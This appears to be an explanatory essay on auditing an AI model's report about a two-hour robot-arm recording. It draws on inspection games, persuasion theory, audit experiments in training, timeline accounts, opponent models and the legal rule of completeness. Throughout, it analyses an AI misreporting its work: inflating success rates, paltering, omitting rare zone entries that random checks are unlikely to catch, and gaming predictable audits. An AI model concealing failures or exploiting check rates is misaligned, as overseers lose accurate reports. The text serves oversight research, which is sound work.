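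*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the economic theory of law enforcement, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance and severity of punishment. Economists and mathematicians also study this problem from the inspector's side. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an *inspection game* as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party follows the rules. The inspector mainly wants to deter violations, and otherwise to detect them as surely and as soon as possible. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s and now includes auditing and environmental monitoring.

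In these games, each side's equilibrium rate surprisingly depends on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the reviewer loses two points for each full check and gains ten for catching a false report. The model gains one point if a false report passes and loses four if the reviewer catches it. In equilibrium, the model reports falsely 20% of the time, because at that rate the reviewer's average gain from a check equals the two points lost. The reviewer checks 20% of reports, because at that rate the model gains nothing on average from a false one.

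If the penalty rises from four points to nine, the reviewer checks only 10% of reports, but the model still reports falsely 20% of the time. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that each side's behavior depends on the other side's payoffs. A higher penalty makes checking less necessary, so the reviewer checks less.

Agarwal and colleagues derive the same effect for a model that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check it. They adjust the rewards of both during training to keep the model honest without making the auditor check everything. In programming tasks with a seven-billion-parameter model, this reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tested.

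A simpler solution is for the reviewer to commit to checking a fixed share of reports. In the first example, if the reviewer always checked 25% of reports, a false report would lose the model a quarter of a point on average, so the model would do better to be honest. An abstract published by the research institute MS2Discovery for a talk by the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel makes a similar point about repeated inspections: an inspector can induce legal behavior by committing to a randomized strategy, as long as some inspections remain. The reviewer must therefore keep checking even after a long run of honest reports, when checking seems wasteful.

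These examples assume that a check always reveals the truth, but a draw of 20 clips is only a partial check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies but lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

### Which facts to check when there is no penalty

Often the most a reviewer can do is reject a report. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) analyze this case in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. In their model, the listener can check at most one of two facts and must decide which. They contrast this with Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, in which an insurer decides whether to pay to check a client's wealth.

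In one of their examples, a job applicant describes their performance in two previous jobs, and the hiring manager has time to interview only one former employer. The manager could let the applicant choose a reference that meets some standard, or could ask about both jobs first and then pick one at random to check.

Letting the speaker choose what to show is sometimes better than checking at random. Suppose an applicant has a score from 0 to 1 in each of two jobs, every combination is equally likely, and the employer wants someone whose scores add up to at least 1. If the employer accepts anyone who can show a score of at least 2/3 in either job, they are wrong one time in six, compared with one time in four with a random check. A high score in one job makes it likely that the total is high enough, even though the applicant chose which score to show.

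When each fact is either a success or a failure, a random check can do better. For example, suppose the robot arm makes three attempts, all eight patterns of success and failure are equally likely, and the model claims that at least two attempts succeeded. The reviewer can watch only one attempt.

- If the reviewer accepts any single success that the model shows, they accept all three patterns with exactly one success, and are wrong in three cases out of eight.
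- If the reviewer has the model name two successes and opens one of them at random, a true claim always passes. A model with only one success must name a failure as well and passes half the time. The reviewer is wrong in 1.5 cases out of eight, or 19%.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better in this example. For the actual recording, a reviewer can do the equivalent by having the model list all 54 attempts it says succeeded, then watching a few at random. At least 30 of those success labels must be false, so checking five would reveal at least one false label about 99% of the time.

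When a report claims that something never happened, no way of choosing clips makup for being able to watch only a few of them. The main principle in Glazer and Rubinstein's paper rests on the observation that a speaker with a bad case can imitate one with a good case, and the listener will notice only if they check the fact that differs. Suppose a recording contains a single zone entry, equally likely to be in any of the 720 segments, and the model writes what it would write about a recording with no entry. A reviewer who watches 20 segments will find the entry 2.8% of the time, however they pick them. They can reject more false reports only by rejecting true ones as well, unless they have outside information, such as a detector's output or a pointer from an opponent to a particular segment.

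### Whether penalties work in training

The penalty condition assumes a model that weighs expected gains and losses. A trained model may not do this, since training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Suppose training compares eight false reports on the robot-arm recording, and each is checked against a separate draw of 20 clips. About half the time, none of the eight draws includes a zone entry, so the model receives no signal that its claim was false.

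Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested how the frequency of audits affects training. They trained a small language model with a reward model that it could learn to exploit. In a random fraction of cases, an audit replaced that reward with the score from two better reward models and fined the model if the original reward had been much too generous. They made the fines larger when audits were rarer, so that the audit probability times the fine stayed constant. Under standard economic theory, all these combinations should deter equally well.

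Rare audits with large fines improved answers less than frequent audits with smaller fines. When audits covered 20% of outputs, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 71.4% of the time. When audits covered 2% and the fines were ten times as large, the figure was 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% with no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the rare, very large fines, which let a few outputs dominate each training update. The rare audits still roughly halved the share of the reward gain that better quality did not explain.

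This result suggests that a penalty of 11 times the gain may work poorly at a detection rate of 8%, although the experiment used text and a model with fewer than two billion parameters. The result also favors watching a few clips from every report over watching a few recordings in full. Watching twenty clips from each report takes as long as watching one full recording out of every 36, but it catches the false zone claim 8.1% of the time instead of 2.8%. A reviewer can combine the two methods, as the fishery does, by ordering a full review whenever a random clip contradicts the report.

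Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with targeted ones, which checked an output when two reward models disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. The two were about equally effective per audit. Under targeted audits, the model produced slightly more outputs just below the threshold than expected, with an excess of 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if the model were learning to avoid a predictable check. A reviewer who always samples the same stretch of footage near the zone could create a similar incentive.

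Training may also affect silence about failures and false claims of success differently. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) tested a method meant to stabilize how models disclose their failures. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced false claims by 12.7 percentage points and silence by 19.1. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it had no detectable effect on the average rate of either. A developer would therefore have to measure omissions directly, since a fall in false claims would not show how much a model still leaves out.

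A model trained with random checks could learn which omissions are safe. Suppose the penalty is twice the gain and the reviewer draws 20 clips. Hiding zone entries then gives the model a higher average reward if there are 14 or fewer, because the reviewer would catch it less than a third of the time. With 15 or more, reporting them is better for the model. The model could therefore learn to report success rates and frequent zone entries accurately, but still write "never" when there were only three entries.

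## Requirements to account for the whole recording

Under a *coverage requirement*, a model's report must account for every part of the recording, including the parts it does not cite. In the strictest version, the model writes a *timeline account* with one line for each of the 720 segments, rather than only claiming that the arm "never" enters the forbidden zone in two hours of footage. It must then describe segment 412, where the arm does enter the zone. If it writes that the arm was outside the zone in that segment, a reviewer can disprove that line by watching ten seconds of video.

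### What the false lines look like

Suppose the arm crosses into the zone in segment 412 and drops an object in segment 414. To support its original claims, the model would have to submit lines like these (the reviewer does not see the last column):

| Segment | Time | Grasp attempt | Arm in zone | What the footage shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | 1:08:20–1:08:30 | Success | No | As reported |
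| 412 | 1:08:30–1:08:40 | None | No | Arm crosses into the zone |
| 413 | 1:08:40–1:08:50 | None | No | As reported |
| 414 | 1:08:50–1:09:00 | Success | No | Object slips and falls |

Strictly speaking, "never" already covers segment 412, so footage of the entry would refute the original report too. Requiring a full account helps more against paltering, where a report misleads without stating anything false. A model that has to account for the whole session must either reveal the failures or write false lines. If it leaves out a failure, it can't explain the omission by saying that it kept the report short, although it may still have misread the segment.

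A false success rate takes many false lines. The model could mark $x$ failed attempts as successes, mark $y$ failed attempts as segments with no attempt, and invent $z$ successes in segments where the arm tried nothing. To show a rate of at least 90%, it needs

$$\frac{24+x+z}{60-y+z}\ge 0.9, \quad\text{which means}\quad x+0.9y+0.1z\ge 30.$$

Each false line adds at most 1 to the left side of the second inequality, so the account must contain at least 30 false lines. If the three zone entries are in other segments, the total is 33 out of 720. The original report needed only two false sentences and twelve genuine clips. An account also makes omissions detectable by developers' honesty tests, which mostly measure false statements.

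### Weaker requirements

At a minimum, a reviewer can ask for a list of the footage the model searched. The list should come from the software that supplies the frames, because the reviewer would have to check a list written by the model. The test system that Xie and colleagues built keeps such a record, and their results show that even a good search can miss much of the evidence. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol saw 32 frames from across the video and could then choose six 30-second windows to examine. Its frames fell within 40.6% of the annotated evidence intervals on average, compared with 19.8% when the windows were evenly spaced.

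A list of the footage a model searched would show when its claim that something "never" happens rests on only 64 frames. The list wouldn't reveal the problem with the robot-arm report, because that model processed the whole recording and its list would be complete and correct.

The reviewer could also ask the model for the strongest counter-segment it can find against each claim. For the success rate, one failed grasp would satisfy this request, and the original report already shows one. For the zone, the model could reply that it found nothing. Footage of the arm entering the zone would then disprove the claim, but it wouldn't show that the model had seen the entry. A better request is for a statement about the recording, such as "The arm came closest to the zone in segment 87," which an opponent model can refute by citing any closer approach.

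A more demanding rule is to count all the relevant events and give a pointer to each. For the grasps, this means a list of 60 attempts with their outcomes. If the model leaves out failures, the total is false, but the reviewer doesn't know where to look for the missing attempts. To leave them out of a full timeline, the model would have to mark those segments as having no attempt. A count doesn't help for the zone, because a count of zero has no pointers and only repeats the claim of "never".

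A list of events is harder to slant if the model makes the list before it receives the question. In the system Zheng and colleagues describe, the component that proposes candidate segments isn't given the question. But it keeps only the highest-scoring candidates, and the model can't cite an event that isn't among them.

### Checking the account

A program can make the first checks without any video. It can confirm that the lines cover the full two hours, add up the successes and compare the total with the claimed rate. It can also compare the number of attempts with the gripper log, if there is one.

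The reviewer then draws lines at random and opens the matching segments. Twenty lines drawn from the whole account would include at least one of the 33 false ones about 61% of the time. Drawing only from the 54 lines marked as successes is much more likely to catch one, because 30 of them are false. The account doesn't improve on the 8% chance of finding one of the three zone segments with an ordinary spot check of 20 clips. Drawing from lines that place the arm near the boundary may not help either, since a dishonest model could mark them as idle.

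An opponent model can compare the account with the video and name a segment whose line is false, such as segment 412, so the reviewer only has to open one clip. The halving exchange described earlier needs up to ten steps to find such a segment. Those steps are unnecessary here because the model that wrote the account has already committed to an answer for every segment. The opponent should also have to explain how correcting the line would change a claim. Otherwise, it could win by pointing out a trivial error, such as a twitch of the arm in a segment marked idle.

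Correcting one line barely changes the success rate, from 54 out of 60 to 53. The opponent can instead list every line it disputes, and the reviewer can check a random sample from that list. Suppose the opponent disputes 30 of the 54 reported successes, and the reviewer opens five of those clips at random and finds that all five show failures. If only 17 of the 30 objections were correct, this would happen about 4% of the time. The reviewer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that at least 18 are correct, so the arm succeeded at most 36 times out of 60, or 60% of the time instead of the reported 90%. If the opponent had picked the five clips itself, they would have shown only that at least five of the reported successes were failures.

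The reviewer should still draw some lines that neither model disputes, because the opponent may have missed the same events as the reporting model.

### Answering without seeing the report

A reviewer who has read that a grasp succeeded may be inclined to see a success. Xie and colleagues note that a verifier tends to confirm a draft answer it has seen, so they hide the answer when they check questions for their benchmark:

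1. A model looks at one randomly timed frame from each of 72 stretches of the video and describes what it sees.
2. A generator uses these descriptions to propose a question, a draft answer and a plan that includes possible counterexamples.
3. The system returns to the video and collects closely spaced frames from the relevant parts.
4. A verifier answers the question from those frames without seeing the draft answer or the reasoning behind it.
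5. Another reviewer, either a person or a separate model, also answers without seeing the draft.
6. Further checks look for missed or double-counted events in nearby footage. For counts and for first or last occurrences, they search more widely and record how much of the video they covered.

If a check fails, the system collects more evidence, revises the question or rejects it. Human reviewers rejected 60 of 370 candidate questions and slightly reworded another 122.

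Hiding the report's answer from a verifier does not correct for selective evidence. A verifier given the ten grasp clips from the robot-arm report and asked "How often does the arm succeed?" would answer "nine in ten" without having seen the report. The wider search in the last step could find the missing failures.

The same method can help check a timeline account. The reviewer draws a sample of segments, gives them to another model, preferably from a different developer, with the values left blank, and compares its lines with the originals. Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as both generator and verifier, so the two could overlook the same event. No participant in their process was trying to get a false answer accepted, so it was also an easier setting than the robot-arm report.

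### How little evidence can be enough

In *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) looked for the smallest set of evidence that settles a claim about a short video. Their benchmark has 195 videos, and each claim is supported, refuted or impossible to decide from the evidence. The evidence for each video averages about 28 short texts: descriptions of still frames, passages of speech and web search results.

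The method adds these texts one at a time, most relevant first, until a model classifies them as sufficient for a confident verdict. It then removes any text that isn't needed for that verdict. If it runs out of candidates before then, it returns "insufficient".

With Claude Sonnet 4, the method used 4.5 texts on average and scored 0.510 (F1 averaged over the three verdicts), while the model scored 0.518 with almost all of the texts. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few videos, the data are also compatible with a real loss of 0.08.

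Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice*, trained an agent to find evidence of misinformation in short videos. The agent reads fewer than eight pieces of evidence per video on average, and a second model uses them to decide whether the video is real or fake. In one example, two captions are enough to reject a video's claim. One describes a woman breastfeeding a cat on a plane, and the other reveals that the scene was staged in a studio.

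The table shows average F1 scores on two collections of videos, with the decision based on different evidence.

| Evidence, in addition to the video's description | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.92 | 65.72 |
| Random pieces, as many as the agent chose | 49.20 | 55.43 |
| The agent's selection | 92.41 | 90.72 |
| All text and speech, and up to 24 images | 91.97 | 87.80 |

The agent's selection did slightly better than all the evidence together. Random pieces of evidence did worse than no evidence, perhaps partly because Zhao and colleagues had trained the deciding model on well-chosen evidence. For the last row, they trained a separate model on the full evidence.

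These results are less encouraging for the robot arm than they look. About two thirds of the pieces the agent read were on-screen text or speech, which can reveal a fake in a single sentence, and the robot-arm recording may contain neither. Each video also had at most 40 pieces of evidence, so eight pieces are at least a fifth of the total, whereas twelve clips are 1.7% of the robot-arm recording.

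The agent also learned from examples in which GPT-5.5 already had the right answer and collected evidence for it. The reporting model collects clips to support a rate of nine in ten in much the same way, but that rate is wrong.

Chen and colleagues' method has a related weakness, because it relies on a model's judgment of when the evidence is sufficient. Of the 89 videos the method got wrong, 36 were undecidable cases where it gave a definite verdict. When the model chose its evidence and gave its verdict in a single pass, it recognized only three of the 59 undecidable cases. Removing unnecessary evidence could also remove a counter-segment. If a model is confident that the arm is reliable after nine successes and one failure, it may be just as confident without the failure.

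Accepting a claim that something never happens also takes far more evidence than rejecting it. Zhao and colleagues account for a similar difference in training by giving the agent a bonus for covering more of the evidence, partly because a real video has no single contradiction that would decide the question.

A reviewer can ask the model for a complete account of the recording and still watch only the clips for lines that an opponent disputes, plus a few random ones. Even Zhao and colleagues' agent gets a thumbnail from every part of the video before it decides what to read.

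### A legal rule for excerpts

The *rule of completeness* applies when a party in court quotes only part of a statement. Bouck (2025) gives the example of a prosecutor who introduces the words "The murder weapon was mine" from a confession in which the defendant also said he had sold the weapon months earlier. Under the rule, the defense can have the court hear that part too.

In United States federal courts, when one side introduces a statement or an excerpt, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the other side add whatever else "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time." The other side can do this without waiting for its turn, and over a hearsay objection, which can otherwise keep out statements made outside court. This wording took effect on December 1, 2023, through the Supreme Court of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023).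 The amendment that the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) ordered for December 1, 2026 affects only Rule 801.

For video, a similar rule would let the opponent add footage to any clip the reporting model cites. If a clip ended before the object fell, the opponent could add the fall. The reviewer would see the clip and the added footage together instead of forming an impression from the clip alone and revising it later.

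According to a federal committee report reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), some courts have held that a party that introduces a misleading excerpt forfeits the right to object to the part that corrects it. Similarly, if a misleading clip needs extra footage to correct it, the added seconds could count against the reporting model's share of the clip budget.

The rule has limits that matter for a long recording. *Evidentiary Irony* (Capra and Richter, 2020) cites a 2018 case in which a court refused to add testimony that came many pages before the quoted passage and was unrelated to it. The same reasoning might exclude a zone entry 40 minutes from the nearest cited clip. But if the claim is about the whole session, fairness calls for including any footage that contradicts it, however distant. A court can also exclude the missing part if the difficulty of proving it substantially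 outweighs its value, according to a committee note quoted by John Marshall Law School (2023).

Rule 106 lets the other side add material but does not require the first side to volunteer it, so the rule helps only if someone knows what is missing. A coverage requirement puts the duty to disclose on the reporting model, which has seen the whole recording.

### Vague lines and brief events

A model can fill in every line and still reveal very little if its descriptions are vague. For example, "Arm active near objects" could describe a success, a failure or perhaps a zone entry. The reviewer can prevent this by specifying the questions and the permitted answers, as in the table of sample lines.

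The model must be allowed to answer "unclear", since something may block the camera. If it marks only the three zone entries as "unclear", a reviewer can find them by opening those segments. If it marks 100 segments as "unclear", including those three, a reviewer who opens 20 at random has about a 49% chance of finding at least one entry. The model's report should therefore not claim "never" while any line about the zone is marked "unclear".

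The segments must also be short. With one line for every ten minutes, the model could accurately write "sorted boxes" twelve times and never mention the zone entries. Even with ten-second segments, the model can miss a brief event if it looks at only one frame in each. If each zone entry lasts two seconds, a randomly timed frame has a 20% chance of catching it, and the model has about a 51% chance of missing all three.

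Chen and colleagues tested whether turning frames into text loses important information. On 60 videos, their model did no better with the original frames than with short written descriptions of them. The frames were stills taken every five seconds, so the test does not show whether a description can capture movement, such as an arm briefly crossing a line.

A model could also write lines for segments it never watched. The arm is outside the zone in 717 segments, so answering "No" every time would be 99.6% accurate. The reviewer can make guessing harder by asking for a detail that changes often, such as which of five objects is nearest the gripper. If the model had looked at only 64 segments and guessed the rest, checking one random line would expose a wrong guess about 73% of the time, and checking five would do so more than 99% of the time.

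Reading the account also takes time. At ten words a line, 720 lines come to 7,200 words, or about half an hour of reading, which is a quarter of the recording's length. With fixed answers, a program can do most of the reading, and the reviewer needs only the totals, the disputed lines and the random draws. The model still has to examine the whole video closely, which may take more work than reading the account.

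### Honest errors and events off camera

A long account gives an honest model many chances to be wrong. If it gets 99% of the lines right, it makes about seven errors in 720 lines and has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of making none. If the reviewer rejected every account with a false line, a good opponent could get almost any honest report rejected.

Current models would probably make more errors than that. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 32 questions that required counting events across a video. It was right 72% of the time when it searched for the evidence itself and 88% of the time when it was given the annotated evidence, so it also makes mistakes about footage it has been shown.

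The reviewer can correct any wrong lines in the model's account and check whether the claims still hold. Two wrong grasp labels would barely change the success rate, but one missed zone entry would refute a claim that the zone was never entered. The reviewer can therefore reject a false claim without deciding why the model made it.

That decision matters when someone is training or penalizing the model. As with omitted clips, the direction of the errors is some evidence, and all 30 wrong grasp labels in the false account report failures as successes. But an honest model's errors could also be mostly in one direction, for example if it often stops looking before a lifted object slips.

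Finally, even a perfect account covers only what the camera recorded. If the camera follows the gripper closely, the arm's elbow could enter the zone without appearing in the picture, so the account should also state whether the whole zone is visible in each segment. If it is visible in 600 of the 720 segments, the model can claim only that the arm stayed out during those 100 minutes. For the other 20 minutes, the reviewer needs another source, such as the robot's own log of its joint positions.
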